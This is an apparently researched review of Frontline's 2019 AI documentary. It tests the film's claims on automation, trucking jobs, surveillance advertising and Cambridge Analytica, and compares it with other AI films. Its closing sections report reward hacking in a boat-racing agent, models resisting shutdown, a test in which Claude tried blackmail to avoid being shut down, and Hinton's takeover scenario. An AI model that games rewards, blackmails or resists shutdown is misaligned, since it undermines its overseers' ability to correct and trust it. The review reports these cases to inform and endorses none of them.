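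In 2021 the self-driving truck company Embark was planning a merger that valued it at $5.2 billion and a product launch in 2024 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *How Embark Trucks Is Driving Innovation*). In March 2023 it laid off 230 people, 70% of its staff (Hope, 2023, *Self-Driving Trucking Company Embark Sold in $71M Deal*). That August, Applied Intuition, which makes software for developing autonomous vehicles, completed its purchase of Embark for about $71 million, less than 2% of the earlier valuation (Applied Intuition, 2023). Embark's trucks had driven 1.5 million highway miles, all under human supervision, and the company retired its fleet of 24 (FreightWaves, *Embark Technology goes private in $71M deal*).

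Other companies went bankrupt or gave up too. The founder of one told Heavy Duty Trucking that making a robot work once is very different from making it work a hundred times out of a hundred. TuSimple, for example, sent a truck 80 miles through Arizona with nobody on board in December 2021, well within Rodrigues's half decade. It never turned that test into a regular service, and two years later it closed its American business.

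Kodiak began driverless deliveries on private roads in a Texas oilfield in December 2024. Aurora started the first regular driverless service on public highways in the spring of 2025, hauling freight between Dallas and Houston. This was about five and a half years after the broadcast, so Rodrigues was somewhat too optimistic about the date and wrong about his own company. "Nobody inside" was also not quite true. FreightWaves' *Aurora goes driverless with partners Uber Freight, Hirschbach* reported that Aurora's chief executive rode in the back seat on the first trip. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer asked Aurora to put an observer back in the front.

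The business was still small in 2026. Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*), about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year. It lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), and planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Its target price for a full service is more than $2 a mile. American carriers' average cost in 2024 was $2.26, so customers are unlikely to get Rodrigues's 50% saving soon. But the business could grow quickly. One carrier plans to add 500 Aurora trucks in 2027 and 2028, and the firm that fits them out is aiming for a rate of 1,000 a year (FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). Kodiak expected to start its own driverless long-haul service by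 the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

### The drivers

Steve Viscelli, the sociologist who drove a truck for his research, estimates that AI could automate about 300,000 trucking jobs "to some significant extent". His estimate is much lower than the two or three million often reported in the press because he counted only jobs on the long highway routes that suit automation. In a 2018 report, he expected people to keep driving at both ends of the journey, possibly for lower pay.

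Shawn Cumbee, interviewed while his truck is broken down in Tennessee, says much the same. He doesn't believe a computer will handle cities or back into a loading dock, though he could imagine it pulling ordinary box trailers. Aurora began with that kind of highway work.

Few drivers have lost their jobs to automation so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.86 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2019 and 2.07 million in 2024. Their median pay rose from about $45,000 to $57,000, slightly more than inflation. Many trucking companies have failed since 2022, mainly because of a long slump in freight. These figures leave out self-employed owner-drivers like the Cumbees, who earned only about $22,000 even before self-driving trucks. Hope Cumbee had to take money from her son's piggy bank to pay for a doctor's appointment. Viscelli blames the long decline in drivers' pay on deregulation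 in 1980 and weaker unions, and says this decline explains why drivers fear automation so much.

### Half of all jobs?

Kai-Fu Lee makes a far larger prediction, that AI will "somewhat or extremely" threaten about 50% of jobs within roughly 15 years. In his book, he wrote more cautiously that automating 40 to 50% of American jobs would be technically possible, but that actual losses would come more slowly.

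Frontline's narrator traces the argument to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who calculated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were vulnerable to automation. They asked AI researchers to judge whether computers could do all the tasks in 70 occupations. They then trained a program on those answers and used it to estimate how likely each of 702 occupations was to be automatable, based on how much dexterity, originality and social skill it needed. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations rated more than 70% likely to be automatable, at some unspecified date. The narrator includes Frey and Osborne's caution that this doesn't mean 47% of people will lose their jobs.

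He doesn't explain the method, which has an obvious weakness. Unlike Barzilay's programs, which learned from patients whose outcomes were known, Frey and Osborne's had to learn from experts' opinions because there were no outcomes yet. "The Future of Employment" gave writers and software developers about a 4% chance of automation, but they were among the first occupations that language models affected.

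Economists' main objection was that a job consists of several tasks, and people with the same job title do different ones. A clerk who also deals with customers, for example, is harder to replace than the job title suggests. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers did. They found that only 9% of jobs were highly automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

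This is a good reason to doubt the 47%, but the 9% may understate job losses, because a company can cut staff without automating anyone's whole job. In the film, Mike Cicco of the robot maker FANUC imagines a team of five shrinking to two "because we automated some level of it". He expects higher output to create other jobs nearby. Harry Cripps, the union president, doesn't believe there will be enough new jobs to replace those lost.

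Jerry Kaplan accepts that half of today's jobs may disappear, but says this is normal because half the jobs of 20 to 40 years ago have disappeared too, citing telephone operators and bowling pin setters. His figure for past losses is doubtful. The economist James Bessen looked at about 270 occupations in the 1950 census and found that automation had eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Kaplan's broader point that job turnover is normal has better support. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940.

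Lee replies that history is a reliable guide only when similar events have happened many times. He counts three inventions as large as AI (the steam engine, electricity and the computer), and says AI is different because it replaces the thinking in a job almost entirely. Three cases are too few to prove either that new jobs will always appear or that they won't.

Frey worries about how long the adjustment takes. He says British wages didn't grow for nine decades during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen gives a milder account, in which real wages rose 12% between 1780 and 1840 while output per worker rose 46%. Still, even if Kaplan is right about the long run, that would be little comfort to someone who spent a whole working life in those decades.

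### Saginaw, robots and trade

The film shows what automation has already done in Saginaw, Michigan, where more than 30% of people live in poverty. Cripps says his factory had about 7,500 union workers in the 1970s and now, "with automation", has about 700. Mike Hicks, the Ball State economist, says offshoring caused "maybe 20%" of job losses and that most of the rest came from "automation or productivity growth".

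Automation mattered in Saginaw, since car makers use more robots than almost any other industry. But Cripps's members work for General Motors, whose share of the American car market fell from about 45% in the late 1970s to about 17% in 2019. GM would have needed far fewer workers even with no new machines. Cripps also drives past a Delphi parts plant that is being demolished. Delphi went bankrupt in 2005 and closed or sold most of its American factories while keeping many of its cheaper ones abroad.

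Hicks's split is based on a calculation he published with Srikant Devaraj in 2015. They calculated that American factories would have needed 20.9 million workers in 2010 if productivity had stayed at its 2000 level. The factories employed 12.1 million, and Hicks and Devaraj attributed the difference to productivity growth.

Susan Houseman, a labour economist, showed in 2018 why this is misleading. Much of the measured growth came from computers and electronics, because statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Without that industry, factory output had barely grown since 2000. Trade can also raise productivity. If a company moves its most labour-intensive work to Mexico, output per worker in its American plants rises even if it adds no robots.

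Hicks's estimate that offshoring caused 20% of the job losses is less controversial than his explanation for the other 80%. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports alone, which is close to Hicks's figure. But Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that robots eliminated about 400,000 American jobs over the same years, a small part of the total. Factories lost nearly six million jobs between 2000 and 2010, and robots didn't suddenly improve enough in 2000 to explain that. The narrator is too confident when he says that "most of the job loss isn't because of offshoring", especially as he offers only Hicks's estimate.

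### Office work first

Lee tells a television interviewer that white-collar jobs are "easier to take" than blue-collar ones, because software alone can do them, while manual work needs hand-eye coordination. He names reporters, traders, telemarketers, customer service staff and analysts. This view was unusual in 2019, and most of the film's images of automation show robots and trucks. His claim has held up very well as a description of what machines can do. Language models could draft reports and write code for millions of people before Aurora had a regular driverless route.

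It is harder to tell whether office workers are losing their jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records covering millions of Americans. It found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs.

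Other researchers found almost no effect on workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to their pay records, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. A team from Yale and the Brookings Institution found no "discernible disruption" in the American job market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The team included Molly Kinder, who warns about automation in the film. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but they did find tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into those jobs.

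These results conflict less than they seem to, because companies that stop hiring juniors will hurt people in their early twenties long before they affect the average worker's pay or the national unemployment rate. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after overhiring during the pandemic, so AI may not be the whole cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same companies to allow for this, which makes their result harder to dismiss. None of these studies covers most of 2026, when AI systems improved a great deal.

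### Women's jobs

Kinder tells an audience in Goshen, Indiana, that women hold more of the jobs at highest risk, such as cashiers and clerks, although pictures of automation nearly always show men. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether women's jobs were at greater risk. *The Rise of A.I. Threatens to Leave Women Behind* (Bellstrom and Hinchliffe, 2019) summarised a McKinsey study which estimated that 40 to 160 million women would need new occupations or skills by 2030, but that about a fifth of both women's and men's jobs were at risk.

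Language models have strengthened Kinder's claim. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that in rich countries 9.6% of women's jobs were in the category most exposed to generative AI, compared with 3.5% of men's. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026) counted about six million American workers who are highly exposed and would also struggle to find other work, because they have few savings or live where jobs are scarce. Of these workers, 86% were women, many in clerical work. This matches Kinder's other point in the film, that people without savings can't take time off to retrain.

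Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI don't necessarily lose them, however. Some of the clearest early losses have been among young software developers, most of whom are men. The number of cashiers, Kinder's example, fell from about 3.6 million in 2019 to 3.1 million in 2024, but online shopping and self-checkout probably explain more of that drop than AI does.

Lee's 15 years run until about 2034. The word "somewhat" makes his forecast hard to prove wrong. In 2023, researchers led by OpenAI's Tyna Eloundou estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by each of 80% of American workers, and at least half for 19%. By the first measure, Lee's 50% came true early. If he meant that half of all jobs would disappear, employment data up to early 2026 show no losses near that scale, and most of them would have to come in the second half of his period.

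## How did it treat power and safety, compared with other films and television?

The film's fourth story turns from employers to the companies that collect personal data. Fanning and Docherty argue that Google and Facebook learned to predict people's behaviour, and that whoever can predict it can also influence it. Zuboff provides the theory, and most of the evidence comes from a Facebook experiment and the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

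### How Google turned searches into money

Zuboff says Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, disliked advertising and had no clear way to make money when the dot-com crash frightened their investors. But the company had records of what people searched for and clicked on, which the industry called "digital exhaust". Google began using machine learning on these records to predict which advertisements a user would click. According to Zuboff, it kept the method and the profits secret until it sold shares to the public in 2004.

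The film doesn't explain why these predictions were worth so much. Google's search advertisers pay when somebody clicks. If an advertiser pays $1 a click and one viewer in 100 clicks, Google earns an average of one cent each time the ad appears. If another advertiser pays 50 cents a click and four viewers in 100 click, Google earns two cents. A company that can estimate click rates will therefore make more money from the same page, and every search gives it more data for the next estimate.

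Zuboff says Google's revenue grew by 3,590% between 2000 and 2004. That figure is the growth from 2001, when revenue was $86 million, to 2004, when it was $3.2 billion. From 2000, revenue grew by more than 16,000%, so she accidentally understates her case.

A bigger weakness in Zuboff's theory is that much of the value of Google's advertisements came from the search itself. Someone who types "cheap flights to Denver" has already revealed what to advertise, whatever else Google knows about them. Google only began choosing advertisements by people's interests across other websites in 2009. Zuboff is right that the company learned from users who had no idea it was doing so, but it needed far less knowledge of their private lives to make its early profits than she suggests. The theory fits Facebook better, because people there usually aren't searching for a product, so the company has to infer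 what they might buy.

McNamee adds that the companies looked for data elsewhere, including records of women's menstrual cycles. His claim gained some support in 2025, when a federal jury in San Francisco found that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had illegally collected data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app.

### Did Facebook use AI to get out the vote?

The narrator says that Facebook "experimented with AI's predictive powers" during the 2010 midterm elections and claimed to have nudged 340,000 people to vote. The figures are accurate, but *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes no AI. The researchers randomly divided about 61 million American users into three groups. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote, an "I Voted" button and up to six pictures of friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000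 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw nothing. Facebook picked the friends' pictures at random, and no program predicted who would respond.

The researchers then checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The reminder without faces made no difference. Bond and colleagues calculated that the message had brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. Together these 340,000 voters were 0.14% of the voting-age population. Most of that total depends on the estimated effect on friends, which was only slightly larger than chance could have produced.

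In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and estimated that it produced 270,000 extra votes. They estimated the direct effect at 0.24 points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44. The effect is probably real, but small and hard to measure.

Zuboff also says that Facebook's researchers celebrated being able to bypass "the user's awareness". This is a poor description of a banner at the top of the page and better fits a different experiment, in which Facebook removed some emotional posts from people's feeds without telling them. The narrator says this showed the company could make users "happy or sad", but according to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a paper on voting reminders, the change was in the emotional language that users wrote. The change was tiny, at about one word in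 a thousand.

The more serious worry is that a company could send such a reminder only to one party's supporters. Mactaggart points out that fewer than 100,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 presidential election. At the 2010 rate, a reminder would have added roughly 30,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, less than half the combined margin even if all of them had gone to one candidate. But in 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. There is no evidence that Facebook has ever targeted reminders by party, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

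### Cambridge Analytica

The narrator says that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting company, harvested the data of up to 87 million Facebook users to target and manipulate voters in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum. Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, investigated for three years and reported her conclusions in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. About 300,000 people took his personality quiz on Facebook, and his app also collected information about their friends. Kogan estimated people's personalities from what they had "liked", and supplied the results for about 30 million American voters. Cambridge Analytica matched these people to voter rolls and consumer records by name, date of birth and location. It then used machine learning to score them on things like party loyalty,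 and grouped similar people as possible targets for advertisements.

The narrator's claim about Brexit is wrong. Kogan supplied data on American voters, which was no use in a British referendum, and Denham found that the company had done little more than analyse some membership data from UKIP, an anti-EU party. She suspected that campaigns had used Kogan's data in the 2016 US election but couldn't establish which data had gone into which campaign. Her letter did not clear the company of wrongdoing, although Byline Times (2020) complained that some Brexit supporters were pretending it had. She criticised the company's handling of personal data and referred its conduct to Britain's Insolvency Service. The company's director, Alexander Nix, later accepted a seven-year ban on running companies.

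Zuboff says that any billionaire can now use these methods to "commandeer the public". But the ICO found that Cambridge Analytica mostly used free, widely available software, and that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not helped to train the models. Some of its employees doubted what their bosses were telling the public. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments also gives reason to doubt Zuboff's claim. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections had no effect on people's choice of candidate.

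Kate Crawford is closer to the truth when she says that the company's tools are ten years old and that newer ones will be more dangerous. In a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots, and the conversations changed their opinions. But the participants were paid to take part, and voters may not bother to have such conversations unpaid.

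### Mactaggart's law

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, became interested in privacy in 2015 when a Google engineer told him at a party that he would be "horrified" by how much the company knew about him. He spent $4 million on a campaign to put a privacy law on California's ballot, against opposition from Google, Facebook, AT&T and Comcast. After collecting more than 600,000 signatures, he offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a similar law by his deadline. The state senate voted for that law 36 to 0.

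The law took effect in January 2020. Californians can ask a company what it has collected about them and tell it not to sell their information. Mactaggart also mentions a right to sue, but this covers only certain data breaches, and the state enforces the rest. In November 2020 voters approved a second Mactaggart measure, which strengthened the law and created a privacy agency. Companies must also honour the one-click browser signal he describes in the film. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the signal. From 2027 browsers will have to offer the signal themselves.

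About 20 states had passed broad privacy laws by the end of 2025, so Mactaggart's campaign had a real effect, but it hasn't much hurt the business that Zuboff describes. Google's advertising revenue nearly doubled between 2019 and 2024. People still have to opt out, and a ban on selling data does little to limit what Google learns from its own search engine.

### Who sets the goal?

Yoshua Bengio sums up the film's view of the danger: "AIs are tools, and they will serve the people who control those tools." If those people oppose democratic values, he says, democracy is in danger. Pedro Domingos warns that the companies that control the algorithms "don't necessarily have the same goals as you". Lee describes AI as a way to maximise an "objective function", a number that a program learns to make as high as possible, and says that at first the goal will simply be to "make more money".

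In all three, the program does what its owners want, and the danger is that they want the wrong thing. The remedies in Frontline's film are therefore political. Mactaggart wants a law, Brad Smith of Microsoft compares AI regulation to safety standards for cars, and Bengio says computer scientists should speak up as physicists did about nuclear weapons. Crawford wants people to know when software is judging them, for example by analysing their facial expressions in a job interview or calculating their risk for a bail hearing.

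Lee's remark could have led the film to a different problem, that a program can raise the number it is trained to maximize in a way its owner never intended. DeepMind's Breakout program did this harmlessly with its tunnel. OpenAI had innocent aims in 2016 when it trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and keep hitting the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race.

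This is the alignment problem, and nobody in the film raises it. Near the end, Bengio says the current use of AI "isn't necessarily aligned" with building a better society, but he is talking about what people use AI for.

The film mentions loss of control only once. This is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. On stage at a Wired magazine event in 2018, Lee calls it a myth that people will wake up one day "enslaved or forced to plug our brains to the AI". The narrator introduces this by saying Lee "dispenses with one common fear", and no one in the film disagrees.

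It was reasonable for the film to spend two hours on harms that had already happened. By 2019, Chinese police were using facial recognition in Xinjiang, and Facebook had let an app take data from millions of people who had never used the app. AI systems at the time were good at single tasks, but none could carry out a long plan of its own in the real world.

But researchers were already taking loss of control seriously. *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, came out four weeks before the broadcast. Russell argues that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. He had just debated this on Facebook with Yann LeCun, another developer of deep learning, and Bengio had joined in. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely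 bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The film didn't need a sixth story about this, but it should have included a reply to Lee.

Bengio comes closest to an answer in his closing words, when he says the stakes are too high to "just race ahead without thinking about the potential outcomes". He has just been talking about threats to democracy, but the warning would apply equally to machines that people can't control.

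### The text generator released that day

On 5 November 2019, the day of the broadcast, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes paragraphs of text. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) and ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported the release that day. OpenAI had announced the program in February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but had held back the full model for fear of misuse. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text, yet it could also answer questions, translate and summarise a little.

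When OpenAI released the GPT-2 model, it reported that people had rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.91 out of 10. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, though OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The film doesn't show any text-generating programs like GPT-2. Timing doesn't fully explain the omission, since GPT-2 had been in the news since February 2019 and Fanning and Docherty included the blacklisting of Megvii that October. A short demonstration would have supported Crawford's argument about manipulation and Lee's claim that software could replace reporters. But few people foresaw how quickly these programs would improve. In *A.I. Revolution*, a 2024 film from PBS's science series NOVA, Bengio says he had expected ChatGPT's abilities to take "many more years or decades".

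### Bengio after ChatGPT

Bengio changed his mind about the danger within months of ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked labs to pause training more powerful systems for six months. In May he signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He then gave up his other research to work only on the threat AI poses to humankind, according to a summary of the NOVA film by Alabama Public Television.

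In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, with $30 million from donors to build safer AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he was responding to evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in the leading models. That October he warned that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he says that several of these concerns had been "only theoretical" until the past year.

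This is a large change from 2019, when he said AIs would serve whoever controlled them. The evidence includes a test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The test was artificial, but a tool that only serves its owner would not do that.

By January 2026 Bengio was more hopeful about a technical solution, according to Fortune (2026). LawZero wants to build a model that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals, which could help scientists and check the behaviour of other AI systems. This is, in effect, the kind of tool that Bengio took AI to be in the film. One difficulty is that companies make money from AI that acts. Another is that anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it which action would work best and having a computer carry out the answer.

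In October 2026 he published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He was asking much more of scientists than in 2019, when he wanted them to warn governments.

### Other films and programmes

Other film-makers of the time did cover the risk of losing control of AI. In Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), Elon Musk warns that a superintelligent machine could become an "immortal dictator". *iHuman*, by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei, premiered in Amsterdam 18 days after Frontline's broadcast. It covers surveillance and Cambridge Analytica too, but its speakers also include Russell and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.

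The CBS programme *60 Minutes* was closer to Frontline. It profiled Lee on 13 January 2019, according to WDEF's *Expert says AI will displace 40% of world's jobs*. In CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, Lee says that human-like general AI is at least 30 years away and "possibly never" coming, partly because he believes in "the sanctity of our soul". The reporter, Scott Pelley, sees software that reads pupils' emotions in class, and talks to a Chinese student who says she never thinks about the data companies collect on her. Frontline has no comparable interview. But Lee told Fanning and Docherty more about state surveillance than he told Pelley. He told Pelley that his firm didn't invest in it, although *60 Minutes* showed his investment in Face++, Megvii's software.

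Less than five years later, Pelley interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who had developed deep learning with Bengio and LeCun. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton says AI systems might escape control by rewriting their own code, and that they "might take over". When Pelley suggests turning them off, Hinton replies that they will be able to manipulate people. He says he can't see a path that guarantees safety.

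NOVA's film covers AlphaGo, Breakout and Barzilay's mammograms again, and adds chatbots, artificial limbs and fake videos. It explains AlphaGo better than Frontline did, because the narrator explains that the program first trained on expert games and later practiced against itself.

*The AI Doc*, which Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell released in cinemas in March 2026, focuses on survival. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks what kind of world his child will live in. He interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whereas Google had turned Frontline down. He also spoke to Bengio and several alignment researchers. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in the film, blames an "arms race" in which companies and countries compete for the lead and neglect safety.

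PBS showed Valerie Veatch's film *Ghost in the Machine* in September 2026 as part of its *Independent Lens* series. *Independent Lens* describes it as an account of the values, biases and power structures behind AI. Like Frontline, Veatch focuses mainly on the people who control the technology, but she also covers Kenyan data workers and AI's environmental harm, neither of which Frontline mentions.

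| Work | What it adds to Frontline's account | What Frontline has that it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) | Superintelligence, military drones | Long reports from China and Michigan |
| *iHuman* (2019) | Researchers who worry about losing control | A trucking family, California's privacy law |
| *60 Minutes* on Lee (2019) | Emotion recognition in schools, a Chinese student | Xinjiang, American workers, Google and Facebook |
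| *60 Minutes* on Hinton (2023) | A direct account of how AI might take over | China, workers, the data business |
| *A.I. Revolution* (2024) | Chatbots, fake videos, clearer explanations | Workers who may lose their jobs |
| *The AI Doc* (2026) | Alignment researchers, heads of the leading laboratories | Workers' own accounts of their pay |
| *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) | Data workers, environmental costs | Company founders, doctors who use AI |

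Frontline is unusual among these works in spending time with truckers and autoworkers. The Wall Street Journal's *'A.I. Revolution' Review* noted that NOVA interviewed nobody from the autoworkers' or truckers' unions. Veatch's data workers are the nearest equivalent, but they help build AI systems, while Hope Cumbee and Harry Cripps talk about what happens to people those systems might replace.
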